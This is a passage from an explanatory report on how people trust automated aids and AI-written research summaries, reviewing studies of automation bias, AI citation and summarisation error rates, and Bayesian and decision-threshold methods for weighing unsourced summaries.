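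The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings than the others, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This is consistent with Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence. However, some of the effect may have little to do with automation. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

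### False alarms

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of under-reliance. They trace many false alarms to designers who ignore the *base rate*, which is how often the problem occurs at all. The share of alarms that are real depends on it:

real share = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that do not. Sánchez gives the example of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When independent researchers tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and about 88% of the alerts were false.

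These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of those patients and about 159 of the 934 without sepsis. Even if it had caught all 66 cases with the same specificity, about seven in ten alarms would still have been false, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

Staff who hear mostly false alarms learn to ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Their distrust is accurate for the average alarm, but it also makes them miss the 22 real warnings unless they have some other way to recognise them. A disclaimer under every chatbot answer could have a similar effect, since it appears whether the answer is right or wrong.

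### Errors that people see

People can also neglect a system that performs better than they do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After answering, they saw the result from a "contrast detector" for each photograph. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen photographs, and they chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own.

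The students gave various reasons. Nearly a quarter of those in one experiment wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Some felt it was only fair for their reward to depend on their own work, a reason unrelated to accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues also suspect that people like to feel in control. They expect high stakes to make under-reliance worse, because people who care about an outcome put in the effort to do the task themselves. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers recalled turning off their automated systems. Their own experiments did not vary the stakes, so the effect of high stakes remains a conjecture.

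In another experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. They were wrong on 27% of the photographs where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that advice given beforehand leads to overreliance, and advice given afterwards to under-reliance. They have better evidence for the under-reliance. A student who sensibly copied a detector that was more accurate than they were would be wrong whenever it was wrong and right whenever it was right, and comparing the two error rates would count this as extreme overreliance. A stronger sign that students relied on the detector poorly is that their errors followed the same pattern whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate.

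Before they started, students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and that another student would make about 46. Such high expectations of a machine are easily disappointed. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people who at first considered an aid trustworthy came to distrust it after seeing it make errors, even if it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored some of their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

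### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this pattern its best-known name in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one task, participants forecast how well business students would do, using information from their applications. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both and some neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even after seeing it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

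Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or the future popularity of a song, then gave them advice and let them revise. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people who had. The soldier-spotting students fit both patterns, since they expected more of the machine beforehand but chose to rely on their own judgment afterwards. Appreciation was also weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when the alternative was another person's estimate. Professional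 forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Aversion therefore depends on people finding out about errors. Someone who relies on a forecast of a student's grades eventually sees the actual grades, but a physician who accepts a wrong figure for readmissions may never see anything that contradicts it.

### Five predictions for AI summaries

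The experiments on complacency, automation bias and aversion used gauges, photographs and forecasts, not accounts of research. The predictions below extend their findings to AI-written summaries. These predictions are this report's own inferences, not findings or proposals of the researchers named above, and later experiments on summaries can count against them.

1. *A good record reduces checking.* A physician who has found a tool's last ten summaries accurate will open fewer of the studies behind the eleventh, especially on a busy day. The effect should shrink or disappear when checking is the physician's only task. The complacency experiments leave some doubt about whether the record has to be good. People also stopped monitoring a routine that was steadily mediocre, so a tool that always sounds the same might reduce checking even without a record of accuracy.

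2. *Readers miss omitted studies more often than false statements.* Skitka's counts do not support this directly, because students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations but missed only 41% of the unannounced events. In that task, however, a gauge or map showed every event that the aid failed to announce. A summary has no such display. A false claim at least appears on the page, where a knowledgeable reader may find it odd, while a missing trial leaves nothing to look at. A fair test would plant both kinds of error in the same summaries and count how many of each the readers find.

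3. *One exposed error lowers trust broadly.* If a physician discovers that the 20% figure is wrong, trust should fall in the tool's other answers too, including those on drug treatments where it is more accurate. This goes further than the studies of visible errors, which mostly involved one task. Lee and Moray's operators kept trusting the controllers that still worked, but a chatbot's topics are not so clearly separate. An explanation of the error should limit the damage, whether or not the explanation is a good one.

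4. *Self-confident experts rely less.* A specialist in hospital discharge should give a summary on that subject less weight than a newcomer would. Whether this helps depends on who is right. It protected the very experienced radiologists from some of the wrong suggestions, but it made Logg and colleagues' professional forecasters less accurate. Since confidence and skill are different things, a test has to measure both. An expert who is confident but out of date should discount a correct summary as readily as a wrong one.

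5. *Where performance is invisible, surface cues govern trust.* Without feedback, a reader's initial belief persists, as in Gao and Lee's equations, so it matters what forms that belief. For a summary, the candidates include fluent prose, exact percentages, a familiar brand and the look of a journal abstract. Of the five predictions, this one has the least support from the older experiments, because most of them gave participants instruments or feedback. To test it, researchers would have to keep the accuracy of a summary fixed while changing its wording and layout, and see whether readers' trust changes.

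## How often are AI-generated research summaries wrong, and in what ways?

Readers can calibrate their trust in a summarising tool only if someone has measured how well it performs. Researchers published many such measurements in 2025 and 2026, and found performance ranging from nearly perfect to mostly wrong. They also counted different things as errors, so it helps to sort errors by what a reader must do to notice them.

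| Error | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | Search for its title |
| The reference exists but does not support the claim | Open the study and look for the claim |
| The conclusion is broader than the study's | Compare the wording with what the study tested, and in whom |
| The summary leaves out relevant studies | Search the literature independently |
| The summary gives studies the wrong weight | Judge the quality of each study |

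An unsourced summary cannot contain an invented reference, but it hides the other four errors. If the physician's paragraph had cited a trial for the 20% fall in readmissions, the physician might have found that the trial reported 12%, or that it enrolled only patients over 75. Without a citation, the physician has no trial to compare the claim with. The physician could still find the Cochrane review and see a different number, but that would not show whether the chatbot had misreported one trial, stretched its conclusion or ignored sixteen others.

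Models tend to leave out references unless someone asks for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten commercial models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any. The paper concludes that asking models for citations causes them to fabricate citations. That may be true, but responses without citations can still contain false claims.

### Invented references

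In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. On 10 March 2026, with web search turned off, they asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics and told it not to invent any. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, then looked for all 300 in PubMed and other databases.

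| Model | Any error | Major error or invented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

Across the three models, 55% of the references contained an error and 28% did not exist. Either number could be reported as the "hallucination rate", depending on the definition. Seifi and Seyfi count any error as a hallucination, even a wrong page number. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, counts only references that nobody can trace to a source.

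The rate of invented references also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine out of ten on a complication of brain haemorrhage. GPT-5.3 invented seven out of ten on skull pressure and none on temperature management. Ten references per topic are too few to rank topics reliably, but a physician who had tested Grok-4 only on skull pressure would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

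Invented references lacked a DOI or PubMed number more often than the others (54% vs. 26%), so a missing identifier is a weak sign that a reference is invented. But three of the 85 invented references had a working identifier.

Some invented references reach the published literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match any database entry because they are badly formatted or cite obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the rate of failed matches before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, this excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references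 were added across the four collections they studied in 2025. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references were later published in journals, 85% of those references remained.

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published a similar audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their software checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, an announcement from Topaz's university. The rate rose from about 4 fakes per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

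These two audits reach similar conclusions but find very different rates of fake references. Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit found 57 fakes per 10,000 papers, or roughly 1 in 7,000 references, given about 39 verified references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27%, or about 1 in 370, for the same archive, PubMed Central. Practical Neurology reports that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which probably explains part of the difference because invented references often lack one. It also reports that the audit could not determine the cause of the fakes, which might include deliberate fraud as well as careless use of AI.

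Neither audit gives an error rate for AI summaries, because many of the references did not come from a model and authors presumably removed some of the fakes. But the audits show that searching for a title is becoming a less reliable way to check whether a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

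### Real references that do not support the claim

Deep-research tools run many web searches before writing a long report with citations. The pages they cite usually exist but often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

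More searching made the models' citations less reliable. GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its claims when it was limited to two tool calls (searches or page requests), but only 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of which fact came from which page.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher, because another language model checked the claims and scored any it was uncertain about as unsupported. The researchers' software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so general background could count as a citation error. Still, these choices are unlikely to explain why the same method gave 79% at one search limit and 17% at another.

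*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through three open deep-research systems, in which separate components search, read and write. Most components made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was that the component coordinating the others gave wrong citations. This suggests that the systems have more difficulty keeping many studies apart than reading a single one.

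Zhao and colleagues believe that misused real references are more common than invented ones, and point out that there is no reliable way yet to detect the misused ones.

### Conclusions broader than the study

A summary can cite the right study and still claim more than the study found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a finding to a recommendation. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

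Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarized all 100, the number of summaries containing one was 19 for Claude 2, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly increased these counts. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

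Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Under the study's strict measure, changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, even though the broader statement may well be true. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

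Two later papers suggest reasons for the pattern. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A tool that paywalls limit to abstracts may therefore overstate what studies found. *Generics in science communication* (2026) proposes that models interpret unquantified statements, such as "exercise improves sleep", more broadly than their writers intended, then pass on the broader meaning.

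### Studies that the summary leaves out

Counting omissions requires knowing everything that a search should have found. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The review had identified 102 articles containing that phrase. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find as many such articles as they could.

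OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 of the 102 articles, and ChatGPT's deep-research mode found 40. Gemini's deep-research mode found 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 15 and the web version of Claude found 7. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. Together, the five tools missed 45 articles. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a summary based on their results would lean towards recent work.

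Limited access to articles explains much of this. When the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Claude Code couldn't retrieve even some free articles, because the American Meteorological Society's website blocked its automated requests. Someone using a chatbot at home may therefore get a summary of only the articles it could access, with no indication of what is missing.

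Finding every use of the phrase "Spanish plume" is demanding, because 84 of the articles mentioned it only in passing. But even of the 18 articles that discussed it in substance, each tool found only between 4 and 12.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that automates the whole process of meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. The system included five of the seven studies that human researchers had used in their own meta-analysis, or six after a correction for differences between the two reviews. This is a good result for an automated system, but omitting one or two of seven studies can noticeably change the pooled estimate.

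What a tool leaves out can also change from one attempt to the next. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep-research agent the same question about cybersecurity ten times. They compared every pair of reports with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in both sets together:

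J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median overlap in cited web addresses was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share about two. They agreed more on the organisations, products and other named things they mentioned, with a median of 0.12. Different pages can support the same claim, so the reports may have been more alike in substance than these figures indicate. The overlap should also be greater for the physician's question, because the number of discharge planning trials is limited and the reports agreed most on categories with few members. But these results come from one question put to one system, so they give little idea of how much greater it would be.

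### Studies that get the wrong weight

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume in substance. All three tools recognised the 18 that did, but they also included 40% to 79% of the articles that mentioned it only in passing, or 34 to 66 articles. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which, judged the tools' syntheses of the literature largely accurate but found little insight in them.

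Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, classify the ways deep-research systems fail. When sources conflict, a system may simply go with one that it found early or that appeared prominently. When evidence is missing, it may fill the gap with what it learned in training.

Besides judging relevance and agreement, reviewers have to decide how far to believe each study. Cochrane's "moderate" certainty rating for its readmissions estimate rests on this kind of judgement. Neither of these papers measured how often an AI summary gives a small, poorly randomised trial as much weight as a large, careful one. Such mistakes would be hard to see in a well-written text. *Deep Research Agents*, a review of these tools in medicine, describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's tool wrote a literature review on signs of disease in the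 eye. Non-experts could hardly tell it from a human-written one.

### Tasks that AI does well

AI performs much better when someone has already chosen the documents and the task is narrow. *Trial Files* is a newsletter for hospital physicians that uses OpenAI's models to summarise abstracts of randomised trials. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, compared 96 abstracts with summaries generated first with the prompt "Summarize this abstract" and then with a detailed prompt that listed what to report.

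| Item | Correct with the simple prompt | Correct with the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |

An item counted as correct only if the summary included it, so the low figures for the simple prompt may largely reflect omissions. The detailed prompt told the model what to include. Only 4 of the 96 summaries contained information that was not in the abstract.

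The team later checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025. They found two errors about comparators, one about sample size, one about the primary outcome and none in the other four categories. A category with no errors in 30 summaries could still have a true error rate of up to about 10%.

These results are impressive for models that were already old in 2025, but they do not show that AI summarises trials as well as people do. One person did each check, and there were no human-written summaries for comparison. The study also had no separate category for the size of the effect, which is what the physician most wants to know about discharge programmes.

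Comparisons with human reviewers are more direct in data extraction, the step in which reviewers copy details from each study into a table. In *OpenExtract*, Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) compared their software with human researchers on a digital health review. Precision (the share of the software's entries that were right) and recall (the share of the right entries that it found) were both above 0.8. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a review of 536 papers in which human reviewers, after training, agreed with each other on an average of 74% of entries. Because human reviewers also disagree, a mismatch between the software and a human record is not always the software's mistake. These results do not show that the software is more accurate than people, since the two reviews used different measures and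 different papers.

*Deep Research Agents* cites a radiology study on screening, the step where reviewers decide which abstracts deserve a closer look. In that study, conventional language models were good at rejecting irrelevant abstracts but differed in how many of the relevant ones they caught. Missing a relevant abstract is worse for a review than keeping an irrelevant one, because nobody sees a rejected study again. People who screen alone also miss relevant abstracts.

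Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a systematic review of 37 studies on using language models for systematic reviews in health research. The researchers who ran the studies judged the models promising in 54% of them, unpromising in 22% and neither in the rest. We would expect such mixed verdicts if writing a review consists of several tasks, some of which AI does much better than others.

### Differences between tools and from month to month

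The same model can perform very differently in different products, so readers who know which model they are using still know little about how well it will search. Claude Opus 5 found 15 of the Spanish plume articles in Claude Code but only 7 in Claude's web version. Logging in to a library changed Claude Code's count far more than switching products did.

Newer models are not always better. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the cited sources supported 77% of claims by Claude Opus 4.5 but 54% of claims by the later Claude Opus 4.6. The rate also fell from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their study overgeneralised more than the older ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references, while Seifi and Seyfi found that GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%. The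 two studies used different topics, so their results do not show that models have become worse, but they give no reason to assume steady progress.

A published error rate may describe a system that has since changed. *GIScholarBench* (2026), a test of models on geographic information science research, warns that companies continually update the models' web versions and do not always document the changes, so the same prompt may later give different results. *Trial Files* used three successive OpenAI models in less than two years.

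To calibrate their trust in the 20% figure, the physician would need to know how often the current version of this chatbot states the right effect size on a topic like discharge planning. None of these studies measured that. The closest results come from two other tasks. When models produced references from memory, 23% to 73% of the references contained an error. In the latest check of *Trial Files*, for which a model took details from a single abstract, the error rate was at most 7% for any one item. The physician cannot tell from an unsourced paragraph which of these two situations it resembles more.

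## How much weight should a summary without sources carry?

The physician cannot look up the trials behind the chatbot's 20% figure, and no published error rate covers the question. The chatbot's paragraph is still evidence for the figure if the chatbot is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. How much more likely determines how far the physician's belief should move. This is how readers should reason, though real readers may not.

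### Updating on a report

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the claim before seeing the summary, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that the tool would make the claim if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if the claim is false. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats AI output as a report whose probabilities depend on whether the true answer is yes or no.

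Suppose the physician thinks there is a 50% chance that discharge programmes cut readmissions by about 20%. Suppose also that the chatbot would give this figure 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. (All these numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the physician should now be 75% sure. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 50 are true and the chatbot would make 45 of them, while 50 are false and it would make 15. So 45 of the 60 claims it makes, or 75%, are true.

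Now suppose the chatbot claims that a single phone call after discharge halves readmissions, which the physician thinks is only 10% likely. With the same ratio of 3, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The physician should take the claim more seriously than before but still think it is probably false. Surprising claims are more likely to be wrong, so a reader should not apply a tool's overall accuracy equally to every claim.

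The weight a summary deserves depends as much on how likely it is to report a false benefit as on how likely it is to report a real one. If a chatbot would report a benefit whatever the trials had found, its likelihood ratio is 1, and its summary shouldn't change how likely readers think a benefit is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often broaden a study's conclusion, which suggests that the ratio for "these programmes work" may be lower than one would hope.

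*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* assumes, as a benchmark, that the reader knows both probabilities, but the physician doesn't. If the chatbot would give the 20% figure falsely only 10% of the time, the posterior is 90%. If that rate is 80%, the posterior is 53%. Until someone measures the rate, the physician knows only that the paragraph could be anything from strong evidence to almost none.

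Asking the chatbot again does not help much, because both answers come from the same model and a false figure that appeared once is likely to appear again. If it always did, the second answer would have a ratio of 1. If the two answers were independent and each had a ratio of 3, the ratios would multiply to 9 and raise the physician's confidence to 90%. An answer from another company's chatbot, trained on much of the same text, would probably have a ratio between 1 and 3.

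### When to act and when to check

Being 75% sure does not tell the physician whether to propose a programme. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision, which is yes or no. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the cost of acting if it is not. Acting gains p · B − (1 − p) · H on average, which is positive when

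p > H / (H + B)

This is the *action threshold*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, physicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

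Suppose a programme would save the hospital $300,000 if the chatbot's claim is true and lose it $200,000 if the claim is false. The threshold is then 200 / (200 + 300) = 40%. The claim of a 20% reduction has a 75% probability of being true, which is above the threshold. The phone call claim, at 25%, would be below it at the same stakes. A hospital that minds a loss twice as much as a missed saving could count the loss as $400,000, which raises the threshold to 57%. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such preferences by weighting harm separately. A fuller analysis would also need a probability for every possible effect, since a true reduction of 11% might recover part of the cost.

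Before deciding, the physician could also ask a librarian to run a search that would settle whether the claim is true. If the claim is 75% likely to be true, the physician would go ahead without the search, so it helps only in the 25% of cases where the claim is false, and is worth 0.25 × $200,000 = $50,000. If the claim is 25% likely to be true, the physician would drop the idea without the search, so it helps only in the 25% of cases where the claim is true, and is worth 0.25 × $300,000 = $75,000. The search is worth more here for the claim the physician would otherwise ignore.

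A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent, including missed benefits, exceeds its cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) turns this rule into two further thresholds for medical tests. The physician should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. If the librarian's search costs $10,000, the lower threshold is 10 / 300, or about 3%, and the upper one is 1 − 10 / 200, or 95%, so the search is justified for nearly any belief about the programme.

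Lower stakes narrow the range of confidence in which checking is worthwhile. If the physician stands to gain $300 or lose $200, and checking takes $60 worth of time, that range is 20% to 70%. A physician who is 75% sure should then accept the claim without checking it. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading material that may be AI-generated, uses a similar rule. Its simulated users accept, verify or discard each item depending on trust, stakes and effort, and they accept everything when nothing is at stake.

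Real checks are imperfect, and a check that cannot change the decision has no value, however informative it is. If a colleague's opinion could only move the physician's confidence from 75% to 60% or 85%, the physician would propose the programme either way. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), language models decided when to test a partner before relying on it. One test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it.

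A check may also fail to catch the error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In simplified form, verifying pays when

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of catching the error) × (gain from correcting it) > cost of verifying

An unsourced summary does badly on this test. Rereading the paragraph is quick but catches few errors, and looking for the trials catches more but takes much longer. Suppose rereading has a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. For the hospital, it is worth 0.25 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $2,500. If a failed programme would only embarrass the physician, a harm equivalent to perhaps $200, rereading is worth $2.50 to them, and they may reasonably not bother.

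Huang and colleagues show that workers can delegate more to AI than their employer would want, even without any bias or mistaken belief about it. A tiny difference in workers' ability to catch errors can separate those who verify the AI's work from those who never do. These results come from a theoretical model, not observations of workers, but they suggest that some of what looks like automation bias is a sensible response to who bears the consequences of mistakes.

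### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Suppose an audit finds that 90 of a tool's 100 summaries are right. A reader who gives each summary a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell from the page which ten are wrong.

This reader has to treat all 100 summaries alike. If the action threshold is below 90%, the reader should accept them all, including the ten errors. If it is above 90%, the reader should reject or check them all, including the 90 that are right. Accepting 90 at random to match the tool's accuracy doesn't help, because on average the reader would accept nine errors and reject nine correct summaries.

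Another reader notices that 30 of the summaries cover topics with few studies. Of these, 21 are right, as are 69 of the other 70. This reader expects 70% accuracy in the first group and about 99% in the second, and is also perfectly calibrated. By accepting the 70 and checking the 30, the reader lets one error through instead of ten.

The first reader, like many of the radiologists in the mammography experiment, cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Calibration requires only that summaries a reader trusts at 90% are right 90% of the time. If 90% of all summaries are right, a reader can achieve that by trusting every one at 90%.

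Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never follow it otherwise. But systematic errors can also look random to a reader if the summary hides the pattern. For example, a tool may fail systematically on small literatures, but a reader who doesn't know the field can't detect this if the summary omits the number of existing studies.

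*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists the kinds of information a reader could use to decide when to trust an AI tool. The tool's past performance supports only a single policy for every case. Details of the case can support a selective policy, as when experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow. The direction of the advice can also support one. If a tool rarely reports a benefit that doesn't exist but often misses real ones, its positive answers are more credible than its negative ones. An unsourced summary gives only the direction, so the reader has to supply the rest.

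### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have often measured appropriate reliance by counting how many correct outputs people accept and how many incorrect ones they reject. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives people credit for agreeing with an AI that merely confirmed what they already thought. They ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, then count only the cases in which the advice could have changed whether the answer was right. They report two ratios:

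relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Suppose a physician answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether treatments work, reads a summary on each, and answers again.

| First answer | Summary | Questions | Final answers that are right |
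|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 21 / 30 = 70%, and relative self-reliance is 3 / 10 = 30%. The physician ends with 74 right answers, more than the 60 they had alone but fewer than the 80 they would have had by copying every summary. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so this physician's reliance is not appropriate by their definition.

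When the physician and the summary disagreed, the physician followed the summary 70% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong. The physician therefore correctly followed it in 70% of cases and correctly rejected it in 30%. These two rates add up to 100% when a reader can't tell right summaries from wrong ones, and to more than 100% when a reader can.

Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. This means they kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Because these rates are so close, participants seem to have stuck with their first answer most of the time, whatever the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues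 instead interpret the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the cost of relying the wrong amount from the cost of relying in the wrong cases. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, then compare four scores:

- R∅, the score from always following whichever is better overall, the AI or the person;
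- R, the best possible score for someone who makes full use of the information in each case;
- Rᵐ, the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person did;
- B, the real person's score.

With Δ = R − R∅, the two losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

In the physician's case, R∅ is 80 and B is 74. To find the other values, suppose that 25 of the 40 disagreements concern well-studied treatments and 15 concern little-studied ones. Suppose also that the summary is right in all 25 of the well-studied cases and in five of the little-studied ones. An ideal reader follows the summary in the well-studied cases and their own judgment in the little-studied ones, which gives 50 + 25 + 10 = 85 right answers. The physician followed the summary 28 times. An ideal reader who also had to follow it 28 times would do so in the 25 well-studied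 cases and three of the little-studied ones, and would get 84 right on average.

Reliance loss is therefore (85 − 84) / 5 = 0.2, and discrimination loss is (84 − 74) / 5 = 2. The physician over-relies slightly, following the summary in 70% of disagreements when 62.5% would be best. Correcting this could recover only one correct answer, while following the summary in the right 28 cases would recover ten.

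Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on law school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was best, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main estimate probably exaggerates what a perfect reader could know, since it treats each case as if its answer were predictable, but a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

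If an AI is usually right, people can raise their score for appropriate reliance just by following it more, without getting better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

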